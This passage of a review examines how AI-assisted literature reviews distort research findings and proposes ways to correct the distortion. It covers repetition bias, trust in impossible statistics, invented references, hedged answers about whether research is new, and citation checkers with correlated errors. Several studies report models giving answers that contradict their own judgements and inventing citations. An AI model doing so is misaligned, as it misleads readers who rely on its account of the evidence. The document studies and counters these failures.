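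In the GPT-4o mini example, an agent might retrieve the paper once and the claim "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" from ten other sites. Schuster and colleagues repeated identical tables, so their results don't show how strong the effect of repetition would be for reworded stories. The models they tested also had to answer without reasoning first, and none had more than 72 billion parameters. When they added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

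Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training for one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

Models can also give too much weight to a claim because it comes with impressive statistics. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. The model then had to give one number. The researchers varied how an analyst in the conversation presented an estimate. It could come with no method, a sensible method, or a sensible method and statistics that were either valid or impossible. They measured the analyst's influence as

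(*y* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

where *y* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's and *c* is the average of the other sources that took a side. The result is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst.

In one conversation, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%, with a confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. A sample of 2,400 would give an interval of roughly 47% to 51%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still estimated 52% to 55%. Influence is how far an estimate lies from the others' figure towards the analyst's, as a fraction of the gap between them. For an estimate of 55%, it is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82.

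When the analyst disagreed with the other three sources, adding valid statistics to a sensible method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of that increase. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect such errors in isolation but don't use this ability when they combine sources. Their detailed results support this conclusion more for some topics than others. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement.

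| Topic and model | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

On retention, these three models gave claims with impossible statistics no more credit than claims with no statistics, as Pradhan and Goley say a rational agent should. The two Claude models' results on disease are much better evidence of the failure. Both identified the specific error at least 96% of the time when they saw the claim alone, yet gave the claim extra weight in the conversation. On advertising, no model identified the error more than 23% of the time even when it saw the claim alone, so the models mostly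 lacked the ability to spot it.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They say that prompts like this produced only blanket scepticism. That description fits Sonnet 4.5, which also relied much less on valid statistics, but not GPT-5.4. The analyst's influence on GPT-5.4 fell by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible but by only 0.04 when they were valid.

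A review should also tell readers when its sources disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models 100 contentious questions with passages on both sides. About half of the claims in the answers were supported by one passage and contradicted by another, and the models made them without acknowledging the contradiction. Prompting the models for balance changed this share by less than two percentage points.

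### Why do answers make new research sound old?

Reviewers often ask whether anyone has studied a question yet. Zyskind took 40 questions from highly rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The papers came out after the tested models' training, and he excluded them from the models' searches. He first asked each model in ordinary language whether anyone had studied the question. In a separate session, he gave the model the papers it had found for its first answer and demanded a yes or no.

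| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

A model that always answered "no" would have scored 100% in the first column, so Zyskind also tested a mixture of studied and unstudied questions. The models classified 89% to 99% of those correctly. When the relevant paper was available, 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers plainly stated that someone had studied the question.

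Most of the unclear answers described the question as open but mostly answered by earlier work. For example, one question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol replied, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

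Zyskind counted a near-match claim whenever an answer implied that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one core part, such as the method or the outcome. Of 43 such claims, 34 were wrong because the paper differed in several core parts. In separate checks, the models rejected 31 of these 34. They kept 230 of 245 correct near-match claims on another set of questions, so the rejections didn't just reflect a general tendency to say no.

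A closely related paper seems to cause much of the problem. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. More capable models judged the questions more accurately but also had a larger gap between their judgements and their answers. The correlation between capability and the size of this gap was 0.81 across 22 models.

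His repair builds the answer from the separate judgements. A template states the model's yes-or-no verdict, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's own check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. This raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Some improvement was inevitable because the template puts the verdict in the answer, and the template doesn't correct wrong verdicts. But just asking the models to start with their verdict helped much less. In a test where all six models had the same papers, that instruction raised the rate only from 52% to 63%, because the models went on to make the question sound partly answered. The full repair raised it to 92%.

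The paper checks also worked better with full texts than with abstracts alone. Astra gave plain answers 92% of the time with full texts and 62% with abstracts, while Sonnet 5.5 did so 90% of the time with full texts and 78% with abstracts.

The sample was only forty questions, so Astra's 8% is three answers, with a 95% interval from 0% to 18%. AI models also labelled the answers and judged how much of each question a paper covered. The readers were AI models too, and nobody has yet tested how researchers respond. The reader models recommended explaining what a project adds to earlier work after 84% of unclear answers and 23% of plain ones, but advised dropping the project only once in 240 cases. After the repair, one pair of reader models still recommended explaining what the project adds about as often overall as before.

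If this habit extends to questions about AI's abilities, an agent that is asked whether anyone has tested current models on diagnosis might say that the study of GPT-4o mini nearly answers the question. That would make the different model and the missing tools look like minor details.

### Invented references

A language model can also cite a paper that doesn't exist. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The researchers' software searched for the titles of 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 that it couldn't match. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking those by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid, about one reference in 3,000.

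At least one invalid reference appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some of these references are to real papers but give the wrong title. The most common error, a wrong title for a paper called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers and probably came from the "cite" button on a conference website. Only 0.86% of papers had a reference that nobody could trace, and AI may not have invented all of those, since one was in a paper from 2022 and others may be to internal reports. If AI caused all of the increase over the earlier average, it affected about 0.7% of papers in 2025. The true share could be higher, because the software compared only titles and would miss an invented reference that resembled a real one.

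Xu and colleagues also asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, to list references in 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% (DeepSeek) to 95% (Hunyuan). The models were asked for a fixed number of references, so these rates are weak evidence of how often invented ones get into papers. The models were also poor at detecting invalid references, averaging 38% correct on a set of 50 valid and 50 invalid ones, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers turned on web search through an outside service, which may not have given the models their full search tools.

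Looking references up properly can prevent invented ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of 49 papers written by an AI system that checks its references. None of the 1,814 references in those papers was invented. But a real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, or point to a paper that a journal has since retracted.

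## How can an AI-assisted review correct for the distortion?

A review can go back to the original study and restore some of the conditions that a finding has lost. The table gives a seven-step procedure for this. Experiments described earlier support some of the steps, while the others are reasonable but lack that support. Nobody has tested all seven together.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Evidence for it |
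|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace each claim to its origin study | Invented references, and claims that changed as people copied them | Tested for finding invented references; only reasonable for following a claim back through its retellings |
| 2. Open the full text | Abstracts that omit the model and settings | Tested: full texts reduced overstatement in Singha Roy and colleagues' reports, most of all with instructions to match the evidence |
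| 3. Record the model, version, date, configuration and comparison | Scores without the conditions that give them meaning | Reasonable; a list of required details did make abstracts of surgical trials more complete |
| 4. Group retellings under their origin study | Repetition that looks like confirmation | Reasonable; Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to ignore repetition was usually not enough |
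| 5. Check for corrections and newer results | Withdrawn and outdated findings | Reasonable; models remember few retractions unaided |
| 6. Judge each source separately before writing | Answers that make a paper seem closer to the question than it is | Tested: Zyskind's models rejected most of their own overstatements this way |
| 7. State each conclusion with its date and scope | Claims about "AI" in general | Partly tested, through the instructions in step 2; nobody has measured the effect on readers |

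### From a claim to its source

A chatbot may supply references that don't exist. Of the 331,809 references that Xu and colleagues collected from 13 models, about half were invalid. Looking references up works well for detecting these, though. When the researchers checked 800 of their software's verdicts by hand, all 400 references it had accepted were real, and 392 of the 400 it had rejected were invalid.

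A real reference may only repeat another source's account of an experiment, so the reviewer should keep following citations until they reach the text that describes the experiment itself. Otherwise, they may miss limits on the finding. For example, a short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. According to Fang and colleagues, the letter now has more than 1,700 citations, often in support of the claim that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citing papers mentioned the restriction to hospitals. That restriction is in the sentence those papers cite, so anyone who opened the letter would have seen it.

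Copying out the exact words that support each claim and noting where they appear also helps. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a ledger of this kind. Its author had read the sources and written carefully, but 5 of the 15 numerical claims in the first draft failed the check. One contradicted its source and four were too broad. Two versions of the draft also attributed the same figure to different arms of an experiment, and nobody noticed until software compared each version with the source. Fifteen claims from one writer are too few to establish a general error rate, but they show that care alone may not be enough.

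If the full text is behind a paywall, the reviewer should mark the finding "abstract only" and keep that label in the conclusion.

### A record for each study

Gringras and Salahshoor wrote the VERSIO-AI checklist for authors, but a reviewer can fill it in while reading. Its 13 items fall into four groups:

- Items 1 to 3 identify the model, how the researchers accessed it, and when.
- Items 4 to 6 cover the model's tier, the scope of the claim and the comparison.
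- Items 7 to 11 are the settings, such as reasoning and tools.
- Items 12 and 13 cover the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

Item 5, the least obvious, is the scope of the claim. Authors declare whether their claim is about the frontier, a system in ordinary use, or one tier of model, and the declaration has to fit the model they tested. A paper on GPT-5.4 mini fails this item if it claims to describe the frontier but can pass if it claims to describe a system in ordinary use.

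The 13 items don't include the score, its margin of error, where the questions came from or who ran the test, so the reviewer should record those too. Many entries will have to be "not reported", which is better than a guess. A language model can draft the record, but a person should check it. When Gringras and Salahshoor had three language models identify the main model in each of the same papers, all three agreed only 79% of the time.

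They also offer an online tool, FRONTIERLAG, that looks up how far behind the frontier a paper's model was. Given the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, it returns the temporal lag, the tier lag and the unreported settings, and classifies the conclusion as being about AI in general or about a particular model. If the paper was not in the audit, the tool looks it up in two public databases. Its results probably depend on the same guesses about test dates and the meaning of "ChatGPT" as the audit's lag figures, so details in the paper itself should take priority. A large lag is a reason to look for a newer test, but it doesn't reverse the result.

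### Twelve pages, two studies

Suppose someone asks in December 2026 whether AI can diagnose patients from written case descriptions, and a search returns twelve pages. Ten derive from the invented study of GPT-4o mini, called Study A here. The other two derive from Study B, also invented, in which a company tested its own frontier model, Model Q.

| Page | Main claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research paper | GPT-4o mini got 41% of 200 cases right | Study A |
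| 2. Abstract page | LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis | Study A |
| 3. University press release | Chatbots are unsafe for diagnosing patients | Study A |
| 4–6. Three news stories | AI fails at clinical diagnosis | Study A |
| 7–8. Two aggregator pages | The same headline, with a November 2026 date | Study A |
| 9. Review article | AI remains unable to diagnose patients | Study A |
| 10. Machine-written summary | Several sources agree that AI cannot diagnose | Study A |
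| 11. Company's technical report | Model Q got 78% of 200 other cases right | Study B |
| 12. News story | AI beats doctors at diagnosis | Study B |

Counting pages gives ten against AI and two for it. Counting studies gives one each. The reviewer then fills in a record for both.

| VERSIO-AI item | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | GPT-4o mini; version not reported | Model Q, first release |
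| 2. Provider and access | OpenAI; access not reported | The company's internal system |
| 3. Test date | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| 4. Tier, and reason for choosing it | Small; no reason given | Largest; the company's newest model |
| 5. Scope of the claim | All language models, which does not fit | Frontier, which fits |
| 6. Comparison | None | 40 doctors, 71% on the same cases |
| 7. Reasoning mode | None available | On |
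| 8. Reasoning effort | Not applicable | Highest |
| 9. Tools and retrieval | None | Web search |
| 10. Scaffolding | Not reported | The company's own, unpublished |
| 11. Prompting | Plain, no worked examples | Not reported |
| 12. Sampling and runs | Not reported | Best of five runs |
| 13. Does the conclusion fit the evidence? | No; one small model became all models | Partly; written cases became diagnosis in general |
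| *Added:* 95% interval | 34% to 48% | 72% to 84% |
| *Added:* who ran the test | A university | The company that sells the model |

The models, settings and cases all differ, so the two results don't conflict, and the gap between 41% and 78% doesn't measure progress. A fair answer would be: "In September 2026 a company reported that its frontier model, with reasoning and web search, correctly diagnosed 78% of 200 written cases in the best of five runs. Doctors averaged 71%. No outside group has repeated the test. In March 2026 GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got 41% of a different set right without tools. Neither study involved real patients."

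A formula shows how little the extra pages add. Suppose *n* sources estimate the same thing, their errors have the same variance *σ*², and the average correlation between the errors of two sources is *r*. The variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent sources would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

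*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Twelve pages with *r* = 0.9 count as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent pages. More pages would hardly help, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 1.1.

In the example, 46 of the 66 possible pairs of pages share an origin study. If *r* is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest, the average *r* is 0.70 and the twelve pages count as about 1.4. The result is below two because averaging over pages gives Study A five times the weight of Study B. Grouping the pages by study first gives the studies equal weight, so the effective count is two. Nobody knows the true *r* for a set of web pages, so counting studies is easier. Even separate studies may not be fully independent if, for instance, they use the same test cases.

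### How should a review treat old results?

Before relying on a study, the reviewer should check whether anyone has corrected or withdrawn it. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that looks up each reference in a database of about 60,000 retractions. But journals retract few AI findings. More often, researchers revise a preprint, as Apple's researchers did with their puzzle paper, or publish a follow-up, as METR did. To find these changes, the reviewer has to open the latest version, check the authors' website and search for papers that cite the study.

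An old negative result, such as GPT-4o mini's 41% on those cases, is still valid for the model tested but is weak evidence about current models. For example, if a small 2024 model has a 95% chance of failing when current frontier models can't do the task and an 80% chance when they can, its failure multiplies the odds that current models can't do it by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

Adjusting the old score upwards instead would be unreliable, because the result depends heavily on a guess about how much ability each setting preserves. In Gringras and Salahshoor's illustration, nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's ability leave 63% of it. Dividing 41% by 0.63 gives 65%. If each setting preserves 90%, only 39% is left, and the same calculation gives an impossible 105%.

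The review should replace the old result with one from a newer test. If there isn't one, it should state that nobody seems to have tested current models. If the test questions are public, the reviewer can run them on a current model, though its training data may have included the answers. Some old failures deserve more weight, for instance when several generations of models have failed the same test without improving. The same is true when a case description left out the laboratory result needed for the diagnosis, because a better model would lack that information too.

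Old reports of success need the same care. A newer frontier model will probably succeed too, but readers may be using a cheaper model or one without the tools used in the test. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model that was tested. And if the test questions were in that model's training data, its score was too high from the start.

A company's test of its own model is still evidence, but the reviewer should look for an outside test and read the company's document for conditions that the headline leaves out. In Study B, for example, the score was the best of five runs, and the average might be no better than the doctors' score. The reviewer should make the same checks on tests by critics with something to gain, such as broadcasters that compete with chatbots.

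### How well do automatic checkers work?

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested whether AI reviewers notice misreported sources. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Ninety of these errors misreported a cited paper. The table gives the average share of those 90 that the AI reviewers found, excluding two small open models that found almost nothing.

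| Planted citation error | Example | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle: a number slightly changed, or a detail of the method dropped | 14.3% becomes 16.5% | 8.7% | 21.5% |
| Clear: a condition dropped, or the type of method misdescribed | "For several leptonic channels" disappears | 13.1% | 31.1% |
| Blatant: a conclusion reversed, or the wrong topic | An upper limit becomes a lower limit | 24.3% | 51.9% |

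The categories combine different errors, so changed numbers and dropped conditions have no separate rates. But on average the systems missed more than two-thirds of the subtle and clear errors in both fields. Each percentage is based on only 15 planted errors, and AI judges decided whether a review had found them. A person also checked one paper and agreed with the judges in 127 of 132 cases.

The averages combine very different results across prompts and fields. On the machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 13% of the citation errors when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 58% with detailed instructions. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to open the cited papers, found 47% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, where no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning it found 53% and had no advantage. The researchers think the models had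 learned enough of that field's literature in training to catch many errors without opening the sources. Models can't have learned sources published after their training, so opening the cited papers should matter more in a review of recent AI findings.

The coding agent Claude Code had access to arXiv but never opened a cited paper in the runs the researchers examined. Skepthical checks at most 13 statements per paper, and its citation check missed errors mainly because it had never selected the sentences that contained them. A review should therefore force the agent to open each source, and should check every sentence that reports a result. The models in this test are no longer the newest, so current systems may do better.

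Rewriting a sentence before checking it can also help. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, tested this on 1,444 expert-labelled citations in information science. Their checker keeps only the part of the sentence that the reference should support, restates it with "The study" as the subject, and joins separate claims with "and". A language model then picks up to ten relevant sentences from the cited paper's full text, and a classifier compares them with the claim. This raised F1, a combined measure of accuracy, above that of an earlier method without the rewriting, by 10% on average with a large language model as the classifier and by 12% with a smaller model. Most of the gain came from better evidence.

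This method has two drawbacks for a review of AI findings. The rewriting removes generalisations that the citing author added, which could hide the fault the reviewer is looking for. He and colleagues also class a wrong number as a major error but an overgeneralisation as a minor one, so "AI fails at diagnosis" might count as minor even though it changes the conclusion more than a slightly wrong score would.

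The figures for checkers can also mislead. Samsonau reports that his program found 98.5% of 68 planted errors, but these were fake citation commands and broken cross-references, so the figure doesn't measure how often the program detects that a source fails to support a claim. When Claude Sonnet judged 379 of the program's warnings on real papers, it classified 60% as false alarms, 14% as correct and the rest as uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from references without a DOI, and Samsonau has since changed how the program matches these.

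### Does an AI checker share the writer's mistakes?

If a language model writes a false sentence because it misunderstands the subject, another model may approve it for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

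*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on a task closer to citation checking, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so unanimous models may be more reliable on clearer cases.

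Several answers from one model add little either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes an automatic checker that graded a small model's answers, eight per question. The checker's errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight answers were equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

A different kind of check is more useful than another opinion. Searching a paper for a quoted sentence or looking it up in a retraction database can't repeat a model's misunderstanding. Using different methods can also make AI checkers' errors less alike. In astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions caught 46.7% and 26.7% of citation errors, respectively, with almost no correlation (0.04) between the errors each found. If their finds were fully independent, together they would catch 61% (1 − 0.533 × 0.733).

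Favouritism between related AI models may be a smaller problem than the gaps in knowledge they share. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that their AI judges gave more credit to reviews by models from the judges' own developer, though these judges had a list of the planted errors. A review team can test its checker using a design from *Verification Mirage* (2026), in which each model judges only wrong answers, without being told which model wrote them. If a model accepts its own wrong answers more often than those of other models, after allowing for how lenient it is in general, its errors as a writer and as a checker are linked.

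### What does the checking cost?

Skepthical costs $2.41 per paper and takes about 24 minutes for a typical 12-page paper. Samsonau's program runs on a single consumer graphics card. For a paper with 50 references, it makes about 800 calls to a language model and takes up to 30 minutes the first time.

People's time is harder to find. One reviewer whom Fang and colleagues interviewed thought that only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might be truly important, and wanted to check those personally but was happy to leave background references to AI. That seems sensible as long as the background sentences do get an automatic check, since old negative results can easily turn into general claims there. The grouping also saves time, because a person would need to read two papers closely for the question about diagnosis instead of twelve pages.
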